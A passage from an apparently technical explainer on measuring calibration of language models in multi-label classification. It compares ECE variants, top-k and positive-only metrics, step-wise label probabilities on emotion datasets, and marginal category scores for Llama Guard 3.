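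The weights are equal only if the positive and negative predictions have the same number of bins. A label with 12 positive predictions can fill at most two bins with at least five predictions each. If its negative predictions stayed in five bins, $E^+$ would have a weight of 2/7, and with the same $m$ and $E^+$, the label's error would be 0.07.

Small bins can also make a perfectly calibrated model appear miscalibrated. The 40 emitted "labour" labels fill five bins of eight. If the model had given each label a score of 0.75, and each had a 75% chance of being correct, independently of the others, some bins would by chance contain eight correct labels and others four. The average gap between score and accuracy would be about 0.12, which would add 0.06 to the label's ECE<sub>ML</sub>. The effect is much smaller for a badly calibrated model, because chance widens the gap in some bins and narrows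 it in others. If the scores had been 0.95 instead, chance would have raised the expected gap only from 0.20 to 0.21.

Henning and colleagues tested their settings by trying 5, 10 and 20 for both the number of bins and the minimum bin size. The fine-tuned classifiers ranked in the same order under all nine combinations. That is good evidence for the full RCV1 test set, where even a rare topic applies to about 1,600 articles on average, but weaker evidence for the 5,000-article sample, where a rare topic applies to about 11.

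### Labels that nobody uses

Separate binning does not solve the problem of labels that never apply. If the model never outputs such a label, every score for it is an assumed zero and no article has the label, so its error is exactly 0. Adding 99 unused topics to "labour" would lower the average ECE<sub>ML</sub> from 0.11 to 0.0011, the same hundredfold drop as with ordinary ECE. The problem is small in RCV1, because 100 of its 103 topics occur in the 5,000-article sample.

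In medical coding, the 3,372 hospital notes in the MIMIC-III test set contain only 4,085 of the 8,930 codes. More than half of the codes therefore never apply to these notes, and a classifier can get nearly perfect marks on those codes by giving them scores near zero.

This can reverse a comparison between models. Henning and colleagues tested BiomedBERT, a BERT model trained on medical text, against PLM-ICD, which adds components for medical coding to BiomedBERT. Both used focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to cases the classifier already gets right with high confidence. The table gives ECE<sub>ML</sub> in percentage points, as the paper does, and macro F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall and averages the result over labels.

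| Medical codes, test set | BiomedBERT | PLM-ICD |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, % | 10.9 | 20.4 |
| ECE<sub>ML</sub>, 144 frequent codes | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| ECE<sub>ML</sub>, 877 codes of medium frequency | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| ECE<sub>ML</sub>, 7,909 rare codes | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| ECE<sub>ML</sub>, all codes | 3.6 | 5.6 |

PLM-ICD is better calibrated than BiomedBERT on frequent and medium-frequency codes and has almost twice the F1, but its overall calibration error is higher because rare codes make up 89% of the set and dominate the average. Its error on rare codes is probably higher because it predicts more of them, and each attempt creates a positive bin in which it can be wrong. BiomedBERT avoids that error by leaving rare codes out. A language model whose unreported labels are assumed to have zero probability would benefit from omitting rare labels in the same way, so ECE<sub>ML</sub> should be reported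 with a breakdown by label frequency, as Henning and colleagues do.

### Results for the two language models

The next table shows the results on the 5,000 news articles, again with ECE<sub>ML</sub> in percentage points. Seventeen topics are frequent (at least 1,000 training articles) and 36 are rare (fewer than 100).

| Model | Confidence | Macro F1, % | ECE<sub>ML</sub>, all topics | Frequent topics | Rare topics |
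|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | verbalised | 46.1 | 19.7 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama, zero-shot | first token | 42.8 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen, zero-shot | verbalised | 38.5 | 28.3 | 18.3 | 34.4 |
| Qwen, zero-shot | first token | 39.0 | 24.7 | 16.6 | 32.0 |
| Llama, retrieval | verbalised | 62.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama, retrieval | first token | 62.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, retrieval | verbalised | 62.8 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
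| Qwen, retrieval | first token | 62.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| BERT, standard loss | classifier score | 66.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| BERT, focal loss | classifier score | 67.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

If the omitted labels received zeros, the language models' numbers depend almost entirely on the emitted labels. The average topic applies to only 3.4% of the articles, and zero-shot Llama found about 74% of the correct labels on the development set, so its $m$ should average about 0.01, which contributes half a point. The remaining 19 points of its 19.7 would have to come from the positive half, so the average gap on emitted labels would be nearly 40 points. That fits its precision on the development set, where 41% of the labels it wrote were right, averaged over topics. An average confidence of about 0.8 would produce a gap of that size. The same calculation for Llama with retrieval and token probabilities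 gives a gap of about 15 points.

A different fill value would change the results. With 0.10 for every omitted label, the negative half alone would contribute about 4.5 points to the zero-shot result and about as much to the result with retrieval, which totals only 8.0. To compare its own model with these results, another group would need to know which value Henning and colleagues used.

Retrieval made by far the largest difference, reducing the error by more than half for both models and both kinds of confidence. Much of this reduction probably came from more accurate labels rather than better estimates of whether the labels were correct. Llama's average precision per topic on the development set rose from 41% to 74%, and that change alone would have made a model that always reported a confidence of 0.9 much better calibrated.

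Whether confidence was verbalised or taken from token probability mattered less, and neither method was consistently better. Without examples, verbalised confidence had the lower error for Llama and token probability had the lower error for Qwen. With retrieval, token probability had the lower error for both, but for Llama the difference was half a point and was reversed on the development set (7.1 for verbalised confidence and 7.6 for token probability). Each language-model result comes from a single run with greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely token, so there is no estimate of how much it might vary. Henning and colleagues trained the BERT model with focal loss five times, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across runs.

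Henning and colleagues conclude that language models with retrieval still fall short of fine-tuned classifiers. The test results clearly support this for F1, but the evidence for calibration is weaker. BERT with the standard loss scored 7.9, practically the same as Llama's 8.0, so the fine-tuned classifiers' advantage in calibration depends on focal loss. On the development set, three of the four retrieval results were better than the best fine-tuned classifier's 8.6. Those results may overstate how well calibrated the language models are, because the retrieval settings had been tuned on the same articles, and a rare topic occurred in only four of them on average.

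Chance in small bins may have the opposite effect. BERT with focal loss had an error of 5.4 on the full test set and 6.7 on the sample, while BERT with the standard loss barely changed, from 7.8 to 7.9. Small bins would produce this pattern if they mainly raised the error of well-calibrated models, and the sample would then understate the best classifier's lead.

The reported language-model results come from two 2024 models and cover only news topics, so they are a poor guide to calibration in current models or on other label sets. Henning and colleagues also tried only the two most common ways of obtaining confidence and leave others to future work.

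### When a written label counts as a "no"

ECE<sub>ML</sub> treats a prediction as positive if its score is at least 0.5. This suits a classifier that scores every label independently, but a language model can write a label whose first token has a probability below 0.5. Suppose its probabilities for the first topic of an article are 0.45 for trade, 0.35 for labour and 0.20 for agriculture. Greedy decoding writes "trade" because it is the most likely. ECE<sub>ML</sub> then counts the 0.45 as a prediction that the article is not about trade. This is most likely to happen when several topics apply, because the probability at each step is split among them.

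Henning and colleagues use the confidence scores as the final prediction, so the threshold affects F1 as well as calibration. Zero-shot Llama has a macro F1 of 46.1 with verbalised confidence and 42.8 with token probabilities, although greedy decoding should produce the same list of labels in both cases. On the development set, zero-shot Qwen had a recall over all predictions of 72.7% and a precision of 43.3% with verbalised confidence, compared with 66.9% and 48.8% with token probabilities. This difference would be expected if more of Qwen's output labels had a token probability below 0.5 than a stated confidence below 0.5. The comparison between the two kinds of confidence is therefore partly a comparison between different sets of positive predictions.

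A written label that scores below the threshold also moves to the negative half, where averaging it with the assumed zeros can hide its error. For example, a model might write a topic for 100 of 5,000 articles with a score above 0.5 and for another 30 with a score of 0.45. If 18 of those 30 labels are right, their scores are 15 points too low. But the 4,900 negative predictions are split into five bins of 980, so the 30 labels share a bin with 950 zeros. If the topic applies to 2% of those 950 articles, the bin has a mean score of 0.014 and an observed frequency of 0.038, a gap of 2.4 points.

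Separating emitted from omitted labels, whatever their scores, would avoid both effects. When a system uses a threshold other than 0.5 for practical reasons, Henning and colleagues similarly suggest splitting the bins at that threshold if the aim is to measure how well calibrated its positive and negative predictions are. For a language model that answers with a list, the practical threshold is whether the label is on the list.

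### Scoring only the most confident labels

Ullah and colleagues deal with the large number of easy negatives by ignoring most of them. Their measure, ECE@k, pools the $k$ highest-scoring labels for each text and computes the calibration error on those alone. They report it for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5. The measure suits applications that act on a short list of candidates. For example, an advertiser deciding how much to pay to show one of the top few adverts needs good probabilities only for those adverts.

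It also makes the scores easy to correct. Ullah and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency and never gives a higher score a lower replacement. On EurLex, a collection of European legal documents, it reduced one classifier's calibration error on the top five labels from 9.25 to 0.59. On a collection of Amazon products with 670,000 labels, it reduced another classifier's error from 12.86 to 0.05. Because the same correction applies to every label, the ranking of labels and the classifiers' accuracy stay the same.

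Henning and colleagues object that pooling the top labels allows errors on different labels to cancel. The near-zero results after isotonic regression are open to that objection, since one correction shared by all labels can fix the average while leaving individual labels wrong. Suppose two labels both score 0.7, but one applies to 50% of its texts and the other to 90%. The pooled correction leaves both at 0.7. Ullah and colleagues leave the calibration of individual labels to future work.

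Their other objection concerns the choice of $k$. A hospital note in MIMIC-III has 15.9 codes on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1. A $k$ of 5 would leave out most of the relevant codes on a typical note, while a very large $k$ would include the easy negatives that the measure was supposed to exclude.

Top-$k$ measures are harder to apply to language models, which may list fewer than $k$ labels. If a model lists two of 103 topics and $k$ is 5, the evaluator has to add three of the other 101, all tied at an assumed score of zero. The choice is arbitrary, and the measure would then depend partly on labels the model didn't score. ECE@1 avoids this problem as long as the model lists at least one label. An evaluator could also set $k$ to the length of each list, which gives the ECE on emitted labels.

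Neither approach replaces the other. In Ullah and colleagues' two-text example, both labels are calibrated but the top-scoring predictions are not, so a good ECE<sub>ML</sub> does not guarantee a good ECE@k. A clinician who relies on the score for one particular code needs calibration for that code, whereas an advertiser who always buys the top-ranked advert needs scores that are calibrated after selection.

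### Scoring only the texts to which a label applies

Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, took a third approach to the easy negatives. Their benchmark consists of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about problems with medical devices, with 1,154 possible labels and an average of 8.8 per report. *MADE* states that assuming zero confidence for the labels a language model omits makes rare labels look better calibrated than they are. Standard ECE was below 1% for many of the less common labels, even though models often missed them.

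They therefore compute the error only on cases in which the label does apply, and name the result ECE<sub>+</sub>. This removes the correct omissions, but it changes what the number means. When every case is a positive, the observed frequency in every bin is 1, and each gap is 1 minus the mean score. With bins weighted by size, the total doesn't depend on the bins at all:

$$\text{ECE}_+ = 1 - \text{mean score on the positives}$$

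In the labour example, the model gave 0.95 to 30 of the 50 labour articles, and the evaluator gave 0 to the 20 it missed. The mean is 0.57, so ECE<sub>+</sub> is 0.43. The missed articles account for 0.40 of that and the model's own scores for 0.03. The measure excludes the ten articles that the model wrongly labelled at 0.95, so the model would look underconfident even though its reported scores are 20 points too high.

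Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE<sub>+</sub> above 0, because a well-founded score of 0.7 still counts as an error of 0.3 whenever the label applies. A system that gave every label a score of 1 on every text would get a perfect 0. The best ECE<sub>+</sub> in the study was 0.45, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that all the models are markedly underconfident. For language models whose unreported labels are assumed to have a score of 0, however, a high value may only mean that they missed many labels. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the worst ECE<sub>+</sub> at 0.97, had a macro F1 of only 0.09. ECE<sub>+</sub> is better understood as the share of correct labels that a model misses, adjusted for the scores of those it finds.

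Agarwal and colleagues did not collect confidence in the omitted labels because the model would have had to list every label that does not apply, which they considered prohibitively expensive with more than a thousand labels. In Henning and colleagues' design, covering the omitted topics would have required 103 follow-up questions per article instead of three or four, each with up to 30 example articles in the prompt.

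### One confidence score for the whole list

An evaluator can avoid missing scores for omitted labels by asking the model for the probability that its whole list is correct. Each article's list then has one score and is marked right or wrong as a whole. This suits a newsroom that publishes some label lists automatically and sends the rest to an editor.

A conventional classifier's usual confidence score for a list of labels is the product of its probabilities for all the individual decisions. Li, Pavlu and colleagues show in *Learning to Calibrate and Rerank Multi-label Predictions* that this product can be wrong even after the evaluator has calibrated every label, because it treats the labels as independent. In the WISE collection of articles, lists with a product of around 0.7 were exactly right about 58% of the time. Among these lists, about 80% of those with one label were exactly right,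 compared with 54% of those with two and 0% of empty lists, since every article had at least one label.

They corrected the product with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. The inputs were the product, the labels, the number of labels, and how often that combination of labels had occurred in the training data. On a sample of 6,000 RCV1 articles, the correction lowered the Brier score for whole lists from 0.175 to 0.123. Isotonic regression on the product alone left the score at 0.175, so the improvement came from the information about the list. A constant prediction would have scored 0.247.

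A language model provides a similar starting point. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in its answer, including the one that ends the list, gives the model's probability of writing exactly that list in that order. This probability will often be too low as a confidence score, because the same labels in another order would be an equally good answer. But Li and colleagues' other inputs are available from the answer's text and the training data, so the same kind of correction should be possible.

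Whether a confidence score for the whole list is useful depends on how often whole lists are right. On the RCV1 development set, Llama with retrieval and token probabilities got 62.9% of its lists exactly right, so there are many right and many wrong lists for a score to distinguish. Without examples, it got only 2.7% right. On medical codes, even the best classifier that Henning and colleagues tested got only about 0.2% of notes exactly right, so a well-calibrated score would be close to zero for almost every note. *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions* (Park and Read, 2022) proposes using the list's expected accuracy as its confidence instead. With an accuracy measure that gives partial credit, a list with 14 of 16 codes right would count for more than one with none right. However, estimating expected accuracy this way requires a probability distribution over the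 possible label sets, which a single written answer does not provide.

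## Emotion labels: what each generation step reveals about labels left out

An evaluator who runs a language model on their own hardware can read the probability of every label at every step, including labels the model never outputs. Ma and colleagues recorded these probabilities on four datasets and found that a label's probability at one step often does not predict what the model outputs later.

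| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Texts with two or more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2018 | English tweets | 11 emotions | 86% |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 7 groups of emotions | 9% |
| MFRC | Reddit comments | 6 moral foundations, such as care and loyalty | under 4% |
| Boxes | Synthetic accounts of objects moving between boxes | the objects in a box | varies |

Ma and colleagues mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in both base versions, which only continue text, and instruct versions, which are further trained to follow instructions. They also fine-tuned the instruct models on the three Reddit and Twitter datasets. The prompt contained ten labelled examples, and the model answered with a list of labels in square brackets. At each step where a label began, Ma and colleagues applied the softmax only to the first tokens of the permitted labels, so the label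 probabilities at each step add up to one.

### One label at a time

Suppose a model reads the comment "They gave me the job! I was sure I'd blown it" and can choose from joy, surprise and fear. It answers "joy, surprise".

| Label | Step 1 | Step 2, after "joy" and a comma | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Surprise | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fear | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An evaluator who used only the first step's probabilities would give "surprise" a score of 0.02, although the model later outputs it with a probability of 0.95. The 0.02 is only the probability that "surprise" comes first.

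The softmax also discards the information that the evaluator needs, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Probabilities of 0.97 for joy and 0.02 for surprise mean that joy's logit is 3.9 higher, but the logits could be 8 and 4.1 or 2 and −1.9. A classifier with a separate sigmoid for each label would turn the first pair into 0.9997 and 0.98, so both labels would clearly apply. It would turn the second pair into 0.88 and 0.13, so surprise probably would not apply. A language model's logits do not have that meaning, but the example shows that one softmax output is compatible with very different evidence about the second label.

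How much a low score should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often labels that do apply also score low. Say surprise applies to 30% of the comments for which the model writes "joy" first. If it scores below 0.05 at the first step in 80% of the cases where it applies and 98% of those where it does not, a low score reduces its probability only from 30% to 26%:

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.98} = 0.26$$

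The real models behaved much like the invented one. Ma and colleagues found that most labels written at the second step had a probability near zero at the first. They also tracked the runner-up, the label with the second-highest probability at a step, in answers where the model then wrote another label.

| Dataset | Runner-up at step 1 comes next, 8B instruct | Same, 70B instruct | If it does not come next, it never appears, 70B instruct |
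|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 43% | 52% | 79% |
| GoEmotions | 58% | 77% | 93% |
| MFRC | 31% | 57% | 96% |
| Boxes | 58% | 58% | 57% |

On SemEval, the larger model left out the runner-up in roughly 38% of these cases (0.48 × 0.79), even though it had room for another label. This is only an estimate because the last column pools all steps. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 and Medusa, a model that predicts several tokens at once.

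Some of the low first-step scores may reflect the order of labels in the prompt rather than the model's confidence. The prompts listed the labels alphabetically, and 96% of the 8B models' predictions followed that order. When Ma and colleagues reversed the list, 72% followed the reversed order and 16% followed alphabetical order. "Surprise" could therefore score 0.02 only because "joy" comes before it in the prompt. This ordering effect also complicates their suggestion that models write the most likely label first, which they base on the first label being right more often than the second.

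### Ending the list

After each label, the model writes either a comma or a closing bracket. It chooses another label only if it writes a comma, and the label probabilities do little to predict which it will write. In most settings, Ma and colleagues found nearly the same distribution over labels whether the model was writing its last label or was about to continue. On SemEval, the 70B instruct model sometimes gave the second most likely label more probability when it was about to stop than when it was about to continue.

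A small difference at the comma can have a large effect on the recorded score. If the model in the job example gives the comma 0.55 and the bracket 0.45, it continues, and surprise gets 0.95. With the two probabilities reversed, it stops after "joy", there is no second step, and the only score for surprise is 0.02. Yet the chance that "surprise" appears in one of the first two places barely differs:

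$$0.02 + 0.97 \times 0.55 \times 0.95 = 0.53 \qquad 0.02 + 0.97 \times 0.45 \times 0.95 = 0.43$$

Summing over whole alternative answers, as Praharaj and Kasundra do for Llama Guard, would include the answer in which the model continued. An evaluator who controls the model could also add the comma, read the probabilities at the next step, and multiply them by the comma's probability.

The answer format also influences this choice. In *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, Choo and Hong (2026) had two models sort 1,441 comments about hospital software into seven domains. The models had to name a main domain and then either a second one or "NONE". Magistral, a reasoning model, answered "NONE" for 96% of the comments, and Qwen3 did so for 54%. When the models had to list all relevant domains before naming the main one, these shares fell to 40% and 0.6%. Additional instructions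 reduced them to 19% and zero.

Qwen3's count of zero single-domain comments was almost certainly too low. Human annotators found a single domain in 17% to 41% of a sample of 150 comments, and Qwen3 had given a second domain to a comment that consisted only of "XAI". The comments were the same under every format, so the change in omissions came from the prompt. A miss rate $m$ estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of prompt examples with several labels.

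### Taking the highest probability over all steps

Ma and colleagues propose scoring each label by the highest probability it reached at any step:

$$s_\ell = \max_r\, p_r(\ell)$$

Here $p_r(\ell)$ is the probability of label $\ell$ at step $r$. In the job example, joy gets 0.97, surprise 0.95 and fear 0.04. The method needs no extra model runs and replaces the assumed zero for an omitted label with a number the model computed.

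That number is the highest probability the omitted label received at any step. If the model always writes the most likely label, an omitted label's score cannot exceed 0.5, because another label was more likely at every step. A decision threshold of 0.5 can therefore remove a written label that scored low, but adding labels the model missed requires a lower threshold. The score also tends to rise with the length of the list, because the maximum is taken over more steps. The method does not correct for early stopping, so surprise still scores 0.02 when the model ends the list after "joy".

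### Agreement with annotators

To test the scores, Ma and colleagues compared them with the share of annotators who chose each label. If two of three annotators chose joy, the target for joy is 0.67. They used GoEmotions, which has an average of 3.6 annotators per text, and MFRC, which has 3.0. With so few annotators, the targets are coarse. They left out SemEval because it has no published individual annotations. Each test set had 200 texts, balanced among those with no label, one label and several, so texts with several labels were much more common than in the full datasets.

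They used three measures. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a form of log loss. L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between scores and annotator shares over all labels, so its maximum is 7 on GoEmotions and 6 on MFRC. Example-F1 computes F1 for each text and averages the results.

The maximum over steps had several competitors:

- Hard predictions score each label almost 1 or almost 0, depending on whether the model wrote it.
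- Compare-to-none takes each label's logit at the first step, subtracts the logit for "none" and applies the sigmoid.
- The unary method asks in a separate prompt whether each label is "reasonable".
- The binary method asks which of two labels fits better, for every pair including "none", and converts the results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank items from pairwise comparisons.

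With seven labels, the unary method takes 7 runs per text and the binary method takes 28. The table gives the results for the 70B instruct model, with a fine-tuned BERT classifier for comparison.

| Method | GoEmotions NLL | L1 | F1 | MFRC NLL | L1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare-to-none | 23.93 | 4.71 | 0.27 | 5.34 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| Hard predictions | 24.11 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 19.70 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
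| Unary | 3.60 | 1.32 | 0.43 | 2.49 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| Binary | 7.62 | 2.64 | 0.41 | 3.55 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Maximum over steps | 4.04 | 1.27 | 0.39 | 2.32 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| BERT | 2.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The maximum over steps reduced NLL by more than 80% on both datasets compared with hard predictions. Much of that reduction probably comes from removing the near-zero scores, since the NLL penalty for a missed label is far smaller at 0.02 than at $10^{-7}$, even if the 0.02 contains no information about the text. The other measures improved far less. L1 fell by 3% on GoEmotions and 14% on MFRC. F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.63 on MFRC and stayed at 0.39 on GoEmotions. For the 8B model, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.39 on MFRC and from 0.32 to 0.34 on GoEmotions.

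Ma and colleagues warn that a constant score such as 0.1 for every label often does very well on NLL and L1 when most labels do not apply. A rough calculation shows how well. If an annotator gives each text about one label on average, which is likely in test sets balanced this way, and NLL adds up the log loss over all labels, the constant's NLL on GoEmotions would be

$$-\ln 0.1 - 6\ln 0.9 = 2.9$$

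That is better than the 4.04 for the maximum over steps. On MFRC, the same constant would score about 2.8, worse than the method's 2.32. Entering 0 for every label would give an L1 of about 1 on both datasets, compared with the method's 1.27 on GoEmotions and 0.92 on MFRC. The evidence that the maximum over steps is informative about labels is therefore fairly good for MFRC and weak for GoEmotions. The study doesn't report ECE, Brier score or AUROC, so we can't tell whether the method scores missed labels higher than correctly omitted ones. That is where it could improve most on assuming 0 for every omitted label.

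Compare-to-none did badly on GoEmotions, with an L1 of 4.71 out of 7. That would happen if "none" scored far below every emotion whenever a text was clearly emotional, so that even emotions that did not apply got scores near 1. The unary method did better than the maximum over steps on F1 and NLL for GoEmotions, but worse on all three measures for MFRC. Its results also depended heavily on the model. With the 8B model, its L1 was above 3 on both datasets.

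Newer models also differ from annotators. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model and annotator distributions over all 28 GoEmotions categories, including neutral, using 40 sampled answers per text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the dataset. On texts where all annotators agreed, RoBERTa scored 0.10 and the four language models in the study scored between 0.31 and 0.56, so disagreement among annotators does not explain the gap. Corrections learned from annotated texts reduced the divergence by at most 14%.

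### Larger and fine-tuned models

Larger models concentrate more probability on a single label. On SemEval, the top label's probability was most often around 0.4 for the 8B base model but close to 1 for the 70B instruct model. This leaves less probability for omitted labels, so their scores are more often close to zero. But the order of those scores was more informative in the larger model. The label with the second-highest probability was more often the next one generated in the 70B instruct model than in the 8B one on every dataset except Boxes, where there was no difference.

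Fine-tuning also concentrated the probabilities, and it improved the labels more than the confidence scores. With the maximum over steps, the fine-tuned model's F1 on MFRC rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but its NLL worsened from 2.32 to 4.87. On GoEmotions, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.57 and NLL barely changed. Ma and colleagues found a similar conflict between Llama 2 70B and its chat version, which generally had higher F1 but worse NLL with the two methods that use label probabilities directly. NLL probably worsens because a fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to its remaining mistakes.

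Fine-tuning can also remove the sequence of steps. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) gives every label its own special token and trains the model to answer with one. For multi-label tasks, it proposes training the model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply, then reading the whole distribution at once. Every omitted label would then get a score from the same step, with no comma or earlier label to influence it. But the labels would still compete for probability. Three labels that certainly apply can average at most 0.33, and three labels would also get 0.33 each if only one applied and the model could not tell which. *Koa-decision* does not specify the training target or the rule for selecting labels, and its main experiments are on single-label tasks.

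### Scoring a label where the answer could branch

Labels with several tokens compete only at some of them. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence–Guided Online Adaptation for LLM-based Multi-Label Classification*, give the example of three research topics, cs.AI, cs.CV.CNN and cs.LG. All three start with "cs.", and after "CV" the rest of that label is nearly certain. The real choice comes right after "cs.", where the model gives CV 0.50, AI 0.30 and LG 0.20. If the label had three other tokens at 0.99 each, its average token probability would be 0.87, which makes an even contest look like a confident decision. (Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.49, so a plain product avoids this problem.)

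Their system, SCOTTA, reuses the model's own confident answers as examples in later prompts, and it needs a score to decide which answers to keep. At each token of a label, the score compares the label's probability with the total for its competitors, the other labels that have matched it up to that point:

$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{label}} + \epsilon}{p_{\text{competitors}} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. For CV, the result at the branch is ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. For AI, it would be ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. SCOTTA then averages the results over the label's tokens, giving the most weight to those where the competition is closest.

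The score has no fixed meaning as a probability, and tokens without competitors can still inflate it. At such a token the competitors' probability is 0, so the logarithm is about 18.4. With the published settings, a token that is exactly as likely as its competitors has 32 times the weight of a token without competitors. A label with one token of each kind would score 18.4/33 = 0.56 instead of 0, and a second token without competitors would raise that to 1.08. Longer label names can therefore score higher at the same level of uncertainty.

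When two labels both apply, they also lower each other's scores, as CV and AI might for an article on both subjects. The formula could score an omitted label at a branch the model reached, as with AI above, but Xu and colleagues compute it only for the labels the model predicts.

The evaluation of SCOTTA used 10,000 texts from each of four datasets: film plots, research paper abstracts, RCV1 news articles and StackExchange questions. It measured macro F1 and micro F1, which pools all labels before computing F1. With GPT-4o on RCV1, the full system raised micro F1 from 63.5 to 65.6 and macro F1 from 57.4 to 61.5. The branch score alone changed micro F1 by only −0.3 points and macro F1 by +0.3. The method for choosing a varied set of examples, without the branch score, raised micro F1 to 63.6 and macro F1 to 59.9. Adding the branch score to that method improved both measures on all four datasets,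 by between 0.8 and 2.8 points.

Those gains are indirect evidence that answers with higher branch scores are more often right. Xu and colleagues did not test calibration or report AUROC, and when they compared the system's components, they did not test a version that replaced the branch score with ordinary token probabilities.

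## Content-safety categories: adding up the answers Llama Guard could have given

Praharaj and Kasundra corrected for early stopping by scoring each label with the total probability of all the answers that include it. They tested this score on Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for spotting harmful messages to and from chatbots.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an answer of up to two lines. The first line is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The prompt in Meta's developer guide, *Llama Guard 3*, lists 14 categories with codes such as S1 for violent crimes and S10 for hate. The answer "unsafe, S1, S3" therefore leaves 12 categories without a score, and "safe" leaves all 14 without one.

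Inan and colleagues read an overall score from the probability of the first token. A moderator can use that score to see how much probability the model gives to "unsafe", but the score is the same for every category.

### Three scores for the same category

Suppose a user asks how to frighten a shopkeeper into handing over the day's takings. Meta lists assault under S1 and robbery under S2, which covers non-violent crimes, so both could apply. In this invented example, the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.40. After "unsafe", it gives S1 0.80 and S2 0.20. If it writes S1 first, it adds S2 with a probability of 0.375 and otherwise stops. If it writes S2 first, it always adds S1. Line breaks and other formatting have a probability of 1, so there are four possible answers.

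| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| unsafe, S1 | 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.625 | 0.30 |
| unsafe, S1, S2 | 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.375 | 0.18 |
| unsafe, S2, S1 | 0.60 × 0.20 × 1 | 0.12 |

With greedy decoding, the model outputs "unsafe, S1". "Safe" is the most likely complete answer, but greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and the most likely first token is "unsafe". Praharaj and Kasundra compare three ways to score a category.

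The usual score for an emitted label is its conditional probability, which is the probability of its token at the step where the model wrote it. For S1 this is 0.80, which does not include the 40% chance that the model would call the message safe.

The joint probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens up to and including the category:

$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_j \mid X) = \prod_{k=1}^{j} P(t_k \mid X, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

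For S1, the joint probability is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. It accounts for the uncertainty about "unsafe", but it also depends on the order of the list. Further tokens cannot raise the product, so the second category in an answer can never score higher than the first. If the answer had been "unsafe, S1, S2", the joint probability of S2 would have been 0.18, even though S2 was certain to come next if the list continued.

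The marginal probability is the total over every answer that contains the category:

$$P(C \text{ appears} \mid X) = \sum_{a \,\ni\, C} P(a \mid X)$$

Here $a$ is a complete answer. S1 appears in three of the four answers, with a total probability of 0.60, and S2 appears in two, with a total of 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30.

| Score | S1 (emitted) | S2 (omitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.80 | (empty) |
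| Joint probability | 0.48 | (empty) |
| Marginal probability | 0.60 | 0.30 |

S2 now has a score that comes from the model. Taking the highest probability S2 received at any step would have given 0.20, from the one step where it was an alternative to S1, and would have left out the answer in which S2 came second. The marginal probability counts S2 wherever it appears, so its position in the answer doesn't affect the score. If the request were repeated many times, the share of answers containing S2 would approach the same 0.30.

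Marginal probabilities do not have to add up to 1. In the example they add up to 0.90, more than the 0.60 for "unsafe", because answers that list both categories count towards each. A model that always listed S1 and S2 together could give each a score close to 1, which no single softmax step could do.

### Searching for the answers

Finding every possible answer is impractical with 14 categories. Even if the model never lists more than three, there are 14 + 14 × 13 + 14 × 13 × 12 = 2,380 ordered lists. Praharaj and Kasundra therefore search only the likely ones:

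1. Start from the prompt and run the model to get the probabilities of the next token.
2. Follow each likely token as a separate path, and multiply the path's probability by that token's.
3. When a path reaches a category, add the path's probability at that point to the category's total.
4. Drop paths that have become too unlikely, and repeat until no path is left to extend.

In the shopkeeper example, the first step creates two paths, and the one for "safe" ends immediately. The other splits into S1, with a probability of 0.48, and S2, with a probability of 0.12, and the search adds these probabilities to the totals for S1 and S2. It then extends both paths. The S1 path reaches S2 with a probability of 0.18, raising the total for S2 to 0.30. The S2 path reaches S1 with a probability of 0.12, raising the total for S1 to 0.60.

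A path should count only once for each category, even if it repeats that category's code. The search also has to continue to the end of each code. If the tokenizer splits "10" into two tokens, a search that stopped at the first digit would add the probability of S10 to that of S1.

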